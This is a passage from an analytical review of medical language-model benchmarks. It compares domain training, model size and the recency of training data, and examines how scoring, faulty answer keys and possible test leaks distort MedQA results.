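On MIRAGE, the small medical model MedGemma 4B scored at most 50.6%, while the larger general model Gemma 3 27B scored 55.3% when answering directly. More reasoning helped Gemma 3 1B reach the 4B models' direct-answer scores, but neither 4B model reached the direct-answer scores of the 27B models.

In a separate experiment with PubMedQA, Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula included the abstract that each question is about, and the gap between MedGemma 4B and 27B closed. MedGemma 4B reached 76.5% with a moderate amount of reasoning, and MedGemma 27B's best was 77.4%, a difference well within the margin of error. Gemma 3 4B, which had no medical training, reached 76.0%, so medical training contributed almost nothing with the abstract included.

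This also helps to explain why retrieval failed in Buskila's experiment. The PubMedQA models always received the one document that contains the answer, whereas a real search has to find it. A hospital with a reliable search system might therefore need only a 4B model to look up evidence, even one without medical training. For questions that rely on the model's own knowledge, a larger model would still do better.

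More reasoning can lower scores when the evidence is already in the prompt. With at least 1,024 tokens of reasoning, MedGemma 4B's score fell from 76.5% to 63.8%. As it kept reasoning, 13.2% of its initially correct answers became wrong, compared with 1.8% for MedGemma 27B on MIRAGE, where the models had no documents.

Without the abstracts, and with direct answers, Gemma 3 27B scored 21.2% on PubMedQA and MedGemma 27B scored 43.3%. Guessing among yes, no and maybe would give about 33%, and Gemma 3 1B scored 40.2%, so the general 27B model must have been avoiding a definite answer or failing in some other systematic way. Medical training seems to have changed that behaviour, so the 22-point gain can't be taken as a measure of added medical knowledge.

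The benefit of medical training was also less consistent on an exam that the models were less likely to have seen. Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula used 655 questions from Israeli board examinations for doctors finishing their specialist training. With direct answers, Gemma 3 27B and MedGemma 27B both scored 48.1%. With the longest reasoning, MedGemma scored 60.3% and Gemma 3 scored 51.0%. At 4B, Gemma 3 did better, with a best score of 52.5% against 43.2% for MedGemma.

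Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula hypothesize that medical training made the small model give confident, formulaic answers, which further reasoning reinforced. Alternatively, MedGemma's training may have resembled the MIRAGE questions more closely than the Israeli exam. Either way, medical training can raise a 4B model's accuracy on familiar exams and lower it on an unfamiliar one.

### Equal training on general and specialised text

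None of the comparisons so far controls for the extra computation used to train a medical model. In *The interplay between domain specialization and model size*, Malaquias Junior, Pires and colleagues (2025) controlled for this by training every copy for equally long. They continued training Qwen2.5 models of 1.5B, 3B, 7B and 14B parameters on Portuguese web pages.

A classifier rated each page from 0 to 5 for its relevance to law, medicine or accounting. The researchers used the ratings to select 8.4 billion tokens for each field from a general collection of about 58 billion. They trained 16 models, one at each of four sizes on law, medicine, accounting and the whole collection. Each model processed 58.7 billion tokens, which took one pass through the general collection or seven passes through the text for a single field.

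The tests were Brazilian professional exams from 2023 and 2024, with 478 questions in law and 368 in medicine. Instead of accuracy, the researchers reported perplexity, which for one question is:

perplexity = 1/P

Perplexity here is 1 divided by the probability that the model gives to the letter of the correct option, so a probability of 50% gives a perplexity of 2 and 1% gives 100. The researchers averaged this over all questions. Perplexity shows small improvements that accuracy would miss, but a few confident mistakes can dominate the average. A model could also lower its perplexity a good deal without answering any more questions correctly.

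The specialised models had lower perplexity than the general ones in all three fields and at all four sizes. As model size increased, this advantage stayed about the same in law and seemed to grow in medicine and accounting. Malaquias Junior and colleagues had expected it to shrink, because larger models have room for both general and specialised knowledge. Perplexity also fell as size increased, so specialised text added to the benefit of size.

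Models with general training did better than the specialised models on exams in other subjects, which were also in Portuguese. This is evidence that the classifier was not simply selecting better-written pages, since that should have improved the specialised models' results on those exams too.

In law, the specialised models also reached their lowest perplexity with less computation than the general ones, by a factor of 1.6 at 1.5B parameters and 4.3 at 14B. The general models needed about 54 billion tokens at both sizes, so the difference between the two factors comes entirely from the specialised models. The 1.5B specialised model needed 33.6 billion tokens, or four passes through the legal text, and the 14B one needed 12.6 billion, or one and a half passes.

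The researchers describe this as greater efficiency in larger models. Another possible explanation is that the larger model began to memorise the repeated text sooner, as the larger models did in Sedova and colleagues' experiments. Under either explanation, the practical advice would be to train a larger model on scarce domain text for fewer passes.

The medical result is less certain than the legal one. The collection contained few strongly medical pages, so the researchers accepted any page rated above 1.4 for medicine but required a rating above 3 for law. Each trend is based on only four model sizes from a single family.

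### A model with 0.1B parameters

The smallest model in these experiments gained almost nothing from its domain text. *MedLLM* (Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) trained a 100-million-parameter model on 29.5 billion tokens of general text, then continued training it on a corpus called MedFineWeb. During the second stage, the model's perplexity on medical text, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between, fell from 27.3 to 13.6, so it became much better at predicting the next token.

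The model's exam scores barely changed over the first 20,000 of the 25,000 training steps. Accuracy rose from 26.5% to 26.7% on MedMCQA, where guessing gives 25%, and from 29.3% to 29.7% on the medical subjects in MMLU. Rahman and colleagues conclude that the model learned the language of medicine without storing the facts that exams test, and that its size was the limit.

The first part of that conclusion is well supported, but the second is doubtful because much of MedFineWeb may not be medical text. The researchers split general web text into 2 million chunks, ranked them separately by similarity to questions from each of MedMCQA, MedQA and PubMedQA, and kept the top half of each ranking. They report that the three halves barely overlapped and came to 3 million chunks, which is impossible with a pool of 2 million. If even two of the halves had barely overlapped, the corpus would have contained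 almost the whole pool, including the text unrelated to medicine.

Storage capacity alone doesn't clearly explain the result either. At 2 bits per parameter, the model could hold 200 million bits, far more than the 9 million estimated earlier for 18 medical textbooks. But Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments imply room for only about 5 million bits if the model sees each fact only 100 times in a mostly irrelevant corpus. A model of this size could therefore fail when trained on an ordinary web corpus, even if it has enough parameters to store the syllabus when trained on cleaner, more repetitive text.

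Rahman and colleagues also fine-tuned MedLLM on each exam's training questions. It then scored 34.9% on MedMCQA, and they report that it beat every larger model they tested. But their comparison scores are suspiciously low. They list BioMedLM at 32.2% on MedMCQA, although its developers had reached 57.3%. MedLLM scored 28.1% on MedQA, only about three points above guessing.

Other results suggest that the minimum useful model size depends on the exam. Malaquias Junior and colleagues excluded models below 1.5B because they did no better than chance on the Brazilian exams. But in Kerner's table, the medical model Apollo 0.5B scored 37.8% on MedMCQA. A useful model for short factual questions might need a few hundred million parameters, and one for long patient cases probably needs more than a billion. No experiment has varied size in this range while holding a genuinely medical corpus fixed.

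### How domain training compares with size

The Gemma results make it possible to express the benefit of medical training as an equivalent increase in size. With direct answers on MIRAGE, Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula estimate that accuracy rises by 14.4 points for each tenfold increase in parameters. When models take the most common of five answers, the rise from 1B to 27B implies about 24 points per tenfold increase. Dividing each gain by the matching figure gives these rough equivalents:

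| Comparison | Gain from medical training (points) | Equivalent increase in size |
|---|---|---|
| Jeong and colleagues, exam questions after fine-tuning | 1.6 | 1.3-fold |
| MedGemma 4B, MIRAGE, direct answer | 3.1 | 1.6-fold |
| MedGemma 27B, MIRAGE, direct answer | 4.6 | 2.1-fold |
| Buskila, MedGemma 4B, MedQA | 6.8 | 3.0-fold |
| MedGemma 27B, MIRAGE, most common of five | 15.7 | 4.6-fold |

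The rows for Jeong and colleagues and for Buskila are the least reliable because they use the rate from MIRAGE, even though the models or questions were different. The range still agrees with Lehman and colleagues' experiments on hospital notes, where the equivalent was a three- or fourfold difference in model size. Extra medical training can determine whether a 4B model or an 8B one is more accurate, but it would rarely make up for a tenfold difference in size.

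The studies disagree partly because they added domain text to very different bases. Meditron's developers had a corpus of 48 billion medical tokens, about 2% as much text as Llama 2 had already been trained on, and the two corpora may have shared some papers. Gains have been larger where developers added more text on a subject that the base was weak in. Malaquias Junior and colleagues cite Code Llama 7B, which Meta trained on 500 billion tokens of code, a quarter of the size of Llama 2's whole corpus. It matched Llama 2 70B at programming, so domain data made up for a tenfold difference in model size in that case.

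Much of the remaining disagreement comes from the choice of comparison model and the scoring method. BioMistral scored higher than its actual base model but lower than a later version of that base. Medical models did worse in a third of their comparisons on written answers, but in only 15% on multiple-choice questions. MedGemma 27B's advantage depended on whether it was allowed several attempts.

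Some studies also measure something other than accuracy. The evaluation of DeFineMed, a set of medical models for German, measured how often a judge preferred one model's answer to another's. A preferred answer may be clearer, more detailed or in better German without being more correct. These results could show that domain training makes a small model more useful to German speakers, but they cannot be converted into exam points or added to the table above.

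The gains from medical training are also much smaller than many of the gaps between developers. No medical model in these experiments beat its true base on an exam by as much as the 24.4 points between Qwen 3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B on MedQA. Original training corpora can differ by more than anything a developer adds later, as BioMedLM's 12.6-point lead over GPT-Neo suggests. But somewhat more medical text is unlikely to explain how a 9B model outscored one with 675B parameters. Better general training, especially more practice at reasoning, probably contributed more.

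## Experiments and benchmarks on the age of training data

A medical model and its base model differ in the subject of their training text and usually in the amount. Measuring the effect of recency requires keeping both fixed and changing only the dates of the text. Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues at DeepMind did this in *Mind the Gap* (2021), using two collections of news articles and one of scientific abstracts.

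For each collection, they trained two models with 287 million parameters on equal amounts of text. One model's text stopped in September 2017. The other's ran to the end of 2019, and the researchers left out the oldest documents to keep the total the same. Both models then predicted the same 24,000 documents from 2018 and 2019, which neither had seen. Lower perplexity means better prediction:

| Collection | Perplexity with recent text | Perplexity with older text | Increase (%) | Share of the recent model's text from 2018–2019 (%) |
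|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT news | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Larger news collection | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16.0 | 34.8 |
| Scientific abstracts | 21.38 | 23.07 | 7.9 | 14.5 |

The disadvantage of older training text was largest where the competing model had trained on the most text from the test period, so the 16% partly reflects how much recent news was in that model's training data. In all three collections, the gap was wider for test documents further from 2017.

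Lazaridou and colleagues then trained a 448M-parameter model on the older news. It was about 60% larger than the 287M model trained on the same text and had 5.5% lower perplexity. But by late 2019, the 287M model trained on recent text predicted both news collections better than the larger model did. The larger model's disadvantage from older training data also grew at about the same rate as the smaller one's, so the extra parameters improved predictions throughout the period but didn't slow their decline.

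These figures allow a rough estimate of how much larger a model must be to make up for older training data. If every further increase of this proportion lowered perplexity by another 5.5%, the out-of-date model would have to be about 1.6 times as large to cancel its average penalty on WMT news, and about 3.2 times as large on the other news collection. The true multiples are probably higher because each increase in size helps less than the last. The estimate is based on two models that are tiny by current standards.

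Performance fell mostly on names and numbers, and more in politics and sport than in lifestyle. For 287 words that had recently become common, such as "Novichok", perplexity on WMT news was 110, compared with 22 for all words. Perplexity on these new words was 695 at their first appearance in a document but 76 at their second if the first was still in the model's context, because the model could copy a new name before it had learned anything about it.

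Two further experiments showed the same contrast in question answering. The first used 438 questions about who held government offices, most of which a model could answer only from its training. Accuracy for 2019 fell steeply as the training cutoff moved back towards 2012. The second used 10,000 questions about news articles from 2009 and supplied the article with each question. A model trained on text up to the end of 2008 did exactly as well as one trained on text up to the end of 2009. The age of the training text, like model size, matters less when the test supplies the evidence.

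### From predicting text to performing tasks

A model that predicts new text less well doesn't always perform worse on a task. Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, fine-tuned the early model GPT-2 on examples from one period and tested it on examples from another. Over five years, scores fell by as little as 1 point for rating restaurant reviews and as much as 40 for guessing a US politician's party from a tweet. Part of the 40-point drop came from a change in each party's share of the tweets. Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015, and by 2020 the ratio had reversed.

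Luu and colleagues also continued GPT-2's pretraining on text from the test period, which helped much less than fine-tuning on task examples from that period. Longpre and colleagues compared the effects of outdated pretraining text and outdated fine-tuning examples by pretraining 1.5B models on web text collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 or 2022, then fine-tuning each on the same examples. A one-year mismatch between pretraining text and test data lowered scores by 0.4 points on average, while a one-year mismatch between fine-tuning examples and test data lowered them by 2.8. Fine-tuning on examples from the test year did not remove the loss caused by mismatched pretraining text.

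Models did worse when their pretraining text was either older or newer than the test. Models trained on text up to 2022 did worse on tests from the Obama years than models trained on older text, although the loss was steeper when the test was newer than the training text. Longpre and colleagues therefore warn that old tests can underrate new models.

*A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models* (2024), a study of social media posts, does not find even this modest effect. Models gained from fine-tuning on examples from the test period whether or not their pretraining text covered that period. For recognising names in posts, the relative gain was 3.5 for models with pretraining text from the period and 3.8 for the others. The paper concludes that adding recent text to pretraining is not a reliable remedy.

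Two studies differ on whether larger models age faster, and neither found that they age more slowly. Longpre and colleagues found that a 1.5B-parameter model was more sensitive to pretraining dates than a 20M-parameter model, which showed almost no penalty, perhaps because it had learned too little in pretraining. *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks* (2021) reports similar trends across model sizes, with larger models scoring higher overall.

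### Models trained on a single year of web text

Lazaridou and colleagues compared only two training periods for their main result. In October 2026, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, reported a much finer comparison. They took three large web corpora, with text from 2013 to as late as 2025, and trained a separate 411M model on each year of each corpus. Every model saw 8.2 billion tokens. They then tested each one on text from the other years and calculated its excess loss:

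ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

L(s, t) is the loss of a model trained on text from year s and tested on text from year t. Subtracting L(t, t), the loss of a model trained and tested on text from year t, adjusts for some years' text being harder to predict.

Excess loss was lowest for neighbouring years and grew smoothly as the years got further apart. It grew faster when the test text was newer than the training text, so a model trained on 2015 text had higher excess loss on 2020 text than a model trained on 2020 text had on 2015 text. All three corpora showed this pattern despite being filtered differently.

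Outdated facts account for only part of the excess loss. In 2017, Common Crawl, the web archive behind all three corpora, began collecting a wider range of sites, and the number of distinct sites doubled in one corpus and tripled in the other two. The share of text that appears to be AI-generated rose sharply after late 2022. Pages from 2024 therefore differ from a model's 2014 training data in the kinds of pages included, as well as in the events they cover.

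The experiment doesn't show whether larger models would be less affected, because Thomas and colleagues trained only one size for it. They also tested 19 open models, from 0.6B to 70B parameters, on dated questions and found that a model's recent scores predict its next ones better than its older scores do. Those models were trained on different texts, so the results can't separate the effects of size and date. The controlled studies described here compare models of different sizes only up to 1.5B parameters.

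Among the 19 models, two sizes from the same family sometimes swapped ranks when the test questions came from a different period. Whether a smaller model outscores a larger one may therefore depend on the dates of the questions.

Thomas and colleagues also ran a medical version of the experiment. They continued training their models on 1.6 million tokens of PubMed text from a single year, then measured how well the models predicted the following year's PubMed text. Training on the most recent year always gave the best result. With papers from other sciences, it was best in only 12 of 18 cases. Recent medical text seems to help a model predict newer medical text, but predicting text is very different from answering exam questions about it.

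### Why knowledge fades before the cutoff

A model can also be out of date on events that its training text covers. In *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*, Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026) trained two 6B models on 2.5 trillion tokens of web text each. One was trained on pages from 2020 to 2024 in the usual random order, and the other on pages from 2018 to 2025 in chronological order.

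The two models did about equally well on general tests but differed on a set of 7,167 questions about facts that change, such as who coached the Charlotte Hornets in a given year. The model trained on shuffled text did best on facts from 2015 and 2020 and scored close to chance on facts from 2024, although its training text ran to that year. The model trained on ordered text did best on recent years and retained less about earlier ones.

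The ordered model's lead on 2024 facts isn't due to ordering alone, because it also read pages from 2025, which often mention events of 2024. Fabre and colleagues got better evidence that the order mattered by saving a version of the model after each year of text. Each version was most accurate on the year just before its text ended.

Other developers' open models showed the same decline in accuracy towards the present. Within a family, larger models were more accurate for every year, but the decline remained, much as Lazaridou and colleagues had found at a far smaller scale. The 6B model trained on ordered text beat larger open models on facts from 2023 onwards because its knowledge was more recent, which is specifically what the test measures.

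Fabre and colleagues suggest that older facts have an advantage because they recur in one web crawl after another. Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) provide medical evidence for this in *Facts Fade Fast*. They turned the conclusions of Cochrane reviews, which pool the research on a medical question, into 16,501 questions. Models had to decide whether the evidence supported a claim, refuted it or was insufficient. Average scores were lower for every year after 2016 than for any earlier year. The models' training cutoffs were in 2023, so a lack of text from 2017 to 2022 can't explain the decline in those years.

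The study also searched the open corpus used to train OLMo 2 and found the titles of older reviews more often than those of recent ones. Mentions of a new finding accumulate as people cite and discuss it, so a model may need text from several years after a discovery to learn it well. The study doesn't rule out that newer reviews also pose harder questions.

Model size predicted these scores poorly. Mistral 24B scored 45.7 on F1, a measure that balances wrong answers against missed ones, while DeepSeek-V3, with 685B parameters, scored 43.8. The medical model BioMistral 7B scored 40.9, ahead of Llama 3.3 70B at 39.3. But F1 here is an average over the three possible verdicts, so a model that seldom predicts one of them can score badly even if it contains a lot of medical knowledge.

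A similar problem affects the comparison of old and new knowledge. In 512 cases, a later review had changed the verdict, most often because evidence that was once insufficient had become sufficient. A model that always answered "supported" would match 43% of the current verdicts and 30% of the outdated ones, so it would appear up to date even with no knowledge of the evidence. Llama 3.3 scored 7.4 points higher against the current verdicts than against the old ones, the best result of the eight models. Some of that difference could come from a bias against calling evidence insufficient.

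### Changed guidelines and the option to decline

Clinical guidelines give a clearer record of when medical advice changed. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduces TempoMed-Bench, a set of 721 multiple-choice questions built from differences between successive versions of guidelines. Each question has five options: one matches the current guideline, one matches an older version, two are plausible but match neither, and one is "I don't know". The researchers asked each question with the options in three different orders.

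Accuracy declined roughly linearly as guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop at the models' cutoffs. Guan and colleagues, like Vladika and colleagues, attribute the decline to newer advice appearing less often in training text. The lack of a sharp drop also means that models correctly answered some questions about guidelines issued after their cutoffs. They may have inferred the answers from trials published earlier or from the wording of the options.

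When a question named an earlier year and asked what the guideline recommended then, the models' accuracy was only 25% to 54% of their accuracy on current recommendations. Models can often give the newer recommendation but fail to match it to the correct period, so outdated information alone does not explain their errors.

In two families, the smaller model scored higher on the main questions. MedGemma 4B chose the current advice 60.1% of the time and MedGemma 27B did so 53.7% of the time. The larger model, however, answered "I don't know" to 24.4% of the questions, and each of those counted as a wrong answer. Removing them from the total changes the ranking:

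| Model | Correct, all questions (%) | "I don't know" (%) | Correct, excluding "I don't know" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | 60.1 | Under 0.1 | 60.1 |
| MedGemma 27B | 53.7 | 24.4 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.6 | 0.5 | 59.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 46.3 | 31.6 | 67.7 |

For MedGemma 27B, the calculation is 53.68 / (100 − 24.36), or 71%. This figure favors the larger model, because it probably declined the questions that were hardest for it, while the 4B model attempted nearly all of them. More cautiously, the 27B model would have had to answer about 26% of the declined questions correctly to match the 4B model. Blind guessing among the four real options would give 25%, so the inversion disappears if the 27B model would have done even slightly better than chance on those questions.

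The Qwen2.5 case is less clear. To match the 7B model, the 14B model would have needed to get 42% of the questions it declined right. That is plausible, since it got 68% of the questions it answered right, but guessing alone would not have been enough.

Declining to answer can also be the better response. MedGemma 27B was less accurate than MedGemma 4B, but it chose outdated or otherwise wrong advice on 22% of questions, compared with 40% for the smaller model. This makes the larger model safer for a doctor who can look up the answer. The smaller model seems inclined to agree with whatever it reads. In a separate test of whether models accepted a given recommendation at different dates, it accepted both the old and the new version at every date in 53% of cases.

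### Supplying the new guidance

One way to correct a model's outdated medical knowledge is to put the current guideline in the prompt. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested this on 14 models with ChronoEvo, a collection of 1,709 revisions to clinical recommendations. Each model received the old recommendation and evidence from the new guideline, and had to write the updated recommendation.

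GPT-5 then judged whether the response recognised the change and whether it applied the change in full. A response could recognise that a treatment now had wider use, for example, but leave out a condition on who should receive it. These are the results for four families, with the smaller model first:

| Family | Sizes | Recognised the change (%) | Applied it in full (%) | Gap between the two (points) |
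|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 4B; 32B | 90.8; 94.0 | 58.5; 63.2 | 32.3; 30.8 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B; 70B | 87.4; 94.1 | 50.7; 59.6 | 36.7; 34.5 |
| MedGemma | 4B; 27B | 88.9; 94.1 | 53.8; 60.4 | 35.1; 33.7 |
| Mistral | 7B; 24B | 89.8; 91.9 | 58.2; 57.7 | 31.6; 34.2 |

Larger models usually used the new guidance somewhat better. In three families, a model seven to nine times as large applied 5 to 9 percentage points more of the revisions in full. But the larger models also recognised more of the changes, so the gap between recognising a change and applying it narrowed by only about two points, and the narrowing was not statistically significant in any of the families. For Llama, the 95% confidence interval ran from a narrowing of 4.6 points to a widening of 0.1, so size may still reduce the gap slightly.

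Results again varied as much by developer as by model size. Microsoft's Phi-4, with 14B parameters, applied 67.5% of the revisions in full, more than Llama 3.1 70B. Qwen3 4B came within about a point of Llama 3.1 70B. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best, at 77.9%, but still had a gap of 20.1 points between recognition and full application. OpenAI has not published the model's size.

GPT-5 also helped to extract and check the revisions, so its errors could affect both the questions and the marking. Two clinicians therefore reviewed 300 responses. They found an even larger gap between recognising the change (92% of responses) and applying it in full (52%). They judged only 61 of the 144 incomplete responses to be clinically wrong.

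Telling Qwen3 4B to prioritize the new evidence made it less likely to repeat outdated advice, but hardly changed how often it applied a revision in full. Automatic search isn't a complete fix either. Guan and colleagues tested GPT-5 on TempoMed-Bench with two search systems. One raised its accuracy on current guidelines by 5.6 points, and the other lowered it by 3.2 points. In one failure they examined, the system had found the right guideline along with other documents that conflicted with it.

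### Why recent knowledge barely affects MedQA scores

Jin and colleagues fixed MedQA's questions and answer key in 2020, so training on text up to 2025 instead of 2023 adds no medical news that would help a model on the test.

Newer medical knowledge cannot explain Qwen 3.5 9B's 24.4-point lead over Llama 3.1 8B, whose declared cutoff is December 2023. For it to do so, roughly 300 questions would have to depend on facts from 2024 or later, and none can. It also cannot explain Qwen 3.5 9B's smaller lead over Mistral Large 3.

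Recent knowledge could even lower a score, because the fixed answer key still lists the old answer if medical advice has changed since 2020. This probably affects few questions, because exams tend to cover settled material, most of which is in standard textbooks.

A later corpus can help a model for reasons other than new medical findings. It may contain more explanations of established findings, since mentions of them build up over the years, and its text may be better in general. When Fabre and colleagues took a model trained on pages up to 2021 and used pages from 2024 for the last stage of its training, its score on general tests rose from 71.7% to 73.2%. They attribute the gain to the quality of the newer pages. A later crawl may also include more copies of the MedQA questions.

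More recent medical facts are thus the least likely of the three meanings of "newer" to explain a newer model's lead on MedQA. Better training methods are a more plausible explanation, including the improvements that the Densing Law describes and more training on tasks that resemble the test.

Small models differ much less on questions about changes in medical advice. On TempoMed-Bench, the seven models with 4B to 8B parameters, from four developers, all answered between 56% and 62% of the questions correctly, excluding "I don't know" responses. Qwen 3.5 9B was not among them, so it is unknown whether its lead on MedQA would carry over. A hospital that needs current advice would have to test the model on recently changed guidelines and count the questions it declines to answer separately from those it gets wrong.

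## How test format, leaks and scoring distort the comparison

Many of the effects credited to size, coverage or age are only a few points wide, and a MedQA score can be off by that much for reasons unrelated to medical knowledge. The easiest error to calculate comes from the limited number of questions. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is:

√(p(1 − p)/n)

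A score of 91.9% on 1,273 questions has a standard error of 0.76 points, so its 95% interval extends about 1.5 points either way. The difference between two models' scores includes the errors of both, so two scores near 92% must differ by about 2.1 points, or 27 questions, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

Nananukul and Kejriwal tested twelve models with published sizes, which form 65 pairs that differ in total size. On MedQA, the smaller model scored higher in 19 of those pairs, but only eight of these leads are too large to attribute to chance. One of the eight is Qwen 3.5 9B's lead over Mistral Large 3, at 2.7 standard errors. Qwen's two-point lead over Llama 4 Maverick could be due to chance, as could the 1.9-point lead that OpenBioLLM 8B had over Meditron 70B in its developer's own table.

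This calculation is slightly too strict because all the models answered the same questions and tend to miss the same hard ones, so comparing them question by question would usually give a smaller error. But the calculation is too lenient for a pair that someone picked out of 65 because the result was surprising. It also assumes that the answer key is right and that the test procedure accurately measures each model's knowledge.

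### Faulty questions and scores near the ceiling

*Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024), which introduced Google's Med-Gemini models, reports a review in which at least three US physicians answered each MedQA test question and checked the answer key. They found that 3.8% of the questions lacked necessary information, such as a figure or laboratory results, 2.9% probably had the wrong answer in the key, and 0.7% had more than one right answer. If those groups don't overlap, they contain about 94 questions, more than the 68 that each of the two best models in Nananukul and Kejriwal's study missed.

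Dropping the faulty questions raised Med-Gemini's score only from 91.1% to 91.8%, which implies that the model chose the keyed answer on about four in five of them. That isn't surprising for questions that were missing a figure but could be answered without it. Matching a wrong key that often would be harder to explain without some memory of the key, but the paper doesn't give separate scores for questions with missing figures and questions with wrong keys.

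Nananukul and Kejriwal had a newer language model, Claude Opus 5.5, audit 612 answer keys from their four tests. It flagged 136, and 125 of those flags survived a second review instructed to defend the published key. Only three of the 125 keys were outdated, which supports the view that changes in medical advice affect few exam questions. Removing all 125 questions raised every model's pooled score by two to three points and left the ranking almost unchanged. This is weak evidence about Qwen 3.5 9B's win on MedQA, however, because Mistral Large 3 was already ahead in the pooled ranking.

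Differences between models also look smaller when scores are high. Suppose a better training method doubles a model's odds of answering correctly. A model at 50% rises to 67%, while a model at 92% rises only to 96%. Sampling error also shrinks near the top, but by less, so the second gain is less than half as large as the first when measured in standard errors. The narrow range of MedQA scores among the larger models may therefore hide substantial differences in ability.

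### The same questions without answer choices

Nananukul and Kejriwal measured how much multiple-choice options help by removing them from the 2,576 questions in MedQA, MedMCQA and MedBullets. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether each free-text answer matched the answer key. Mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Marking errors are unlikely to explain the drop, since an independent licensed veterinarian agreed with 49 of the 50 verdicts they reviewed.

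Guessing accounts for some of the drop. A model that knew 76% of the answers and guessed among four options on the rest would score about 82%. Some questions also make little sense without their options. One from MedMCQA asks for "the true statement" about a lower baby molar, and nobody could tell which of many true statements is marked correct. The 31-point drop therefore overstates how much knowledge the models lack.

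When the answer options were removed, the average lead of each provider's larger model over its smaller one grew from 10.1 to 13.4 percentage points, rising in all six pairs. Nananukul and Kejriwal conclude that multiple choice makes small models look closer to large ones than they are. That is right in percentage points, but the gap was narrower with the options because scores were closer to the 100% ceiling. With the options, the larger models averaged 87.3% and the smaller ones 77.3%, so the larger models had about twice the odds of a correct answer. Without the options, the averages were 57.6% and 44.2%, and the larger models had 1.7 times the odds. According to the paper's supplement, the widening disappears on the odds scale.

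The effect on individual size inversions was much larger. These are the eight MedQA leads that chance can't easily explain:

| Smaller model | Larger model | Smaller model's lead with options (points) | Lead without options (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | 18.1 | 8.0 |
| MedGemma 4B | Ministral 8B | 8.2 | −6.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | GPT-OSS 20B | 6.6 | −6.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Mistral Large 3 | 5.2 | 3.3 |
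| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick | 4.1 | 8.1 |
| MedGemma 27B | Mistral Large 3 | 3.2 | −9.5 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | Mistral Large 3 | 3.1 | −10.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | Mistral Large 3 | 3.1 | −0.3 |

The smaller model stayed ahead in only three of the eight pairs. Qwen 3.5 9B went from three points ahead of Mistral Large 3 to ten points behind.

The missing options may not be the only reason accuracy fell. Qwen 3.5 9B used about 5,700 tokens per question with the options and about 530 without them, which suggests that it was no longer reasoning at length. Mistral Large 3's token use fell less sharply, from about 1,700 to 400. The three models that lost the most accuracy, Qwen 3.5 9B and both MedGemmas, also cut their token use the most, by a factor of roughly nine to eleven.

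Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that medically trained models rely more on the options than general models do, but shorter reasoning would fit the figures equally well. Turning off reasoning lowered Qwen 3.5 9B's score on the multiple-choice questions by only about three points, but the drop could be larger when a model has to produce the answer itself. So far, the Qwen model has beaten Mistral Large 3 on MedQA only when it could see the options and was allowed to reason at length.

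### Why reconstructed questions don't prove a leak

Nananukul and Kejriwal also reversed the task. Each model saw only the answer options and a hint about the type of exam, and had to write the question. Qwen 3.7 Plus matched 26.8% of the hidden questions and GPT-5.6 Luna matched 25.9%, while Llama 3.1 8B matched 9.3%. Models that reconstructed more questions tended to score higher on the exams, with a correlation of 0.87. On average, a model's multiple-choice accuracy was 7.4 points higher on the questions it could reconstruct than on the rest.

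Leaked questions would produce this result, but a capable model can also infer a question from its options. If the options include haemophilia A and von Willebrand disease, the question is probably about a patient who bleeds or bruises easily. Two independent runs of Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed 120 of the successful reconstructions. Both rated 107 as inferable from the options and textbook knowledge, and neither found one that reproduced a distinctive detail of the original. This evidence is weak because the prompt had told the models to write a minimal question without inventing details about the patient.

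The 7.4-point difference could also arise because easy questions are easier to reconstruct. Among models given the same question, those that could reconstruct it were not significantly more likely to answer it correctly.

They also gave each model the first half of 180 questions and asked for the rest. Naming the dataset, which should help a model that has memorised it, made almost no difference to how closely the completions matched the originals. Near-verbatim completions were rare, at 10 of 2,160 with the name and 4 of 2,160 without it.

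None of this rules out a leak. A model that can't reconstruct a question may still have been trained on it and have learned which option is right.

The probe does not support the idea that leaked questions caused the inversion between Qwen 3.5 9B and Mistral Large 3. Qwen reconstructed 15.4% of the MedQA questions and Mistral 24.4%. Qwen's rate on MedBullets was almost the same, at 14.9%, although its exam score there was 14.7 points lower. A memorised answer should also be available without the options, but removing them lowered Qwen's accuracy by 37 points. Qwen could still have memorised which option to choose, so a leak remains possible, but nobody has found positive evidence of one.

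### Practice at the test task

Training can also prepare a model for a benchmark without including any of its questions. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) use "training on the test task" for the growing set of practices that bring training closer to the test. Developers may add question-and-answer examples to the pretraining corpus or choose the data mixture that gives the best benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't regard this as cheating, but it can make a model look more knowledgeable than an equally good one with less of this training.

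They tested 56 base models of 70 million to 70 billion parameters on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They then fitted this formula:

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is accuracy, C is training computation and r is the score from guessing. Accuracy rises above r once log C passes the threshold c, and α sets how fast it rises. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computation. That lead was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

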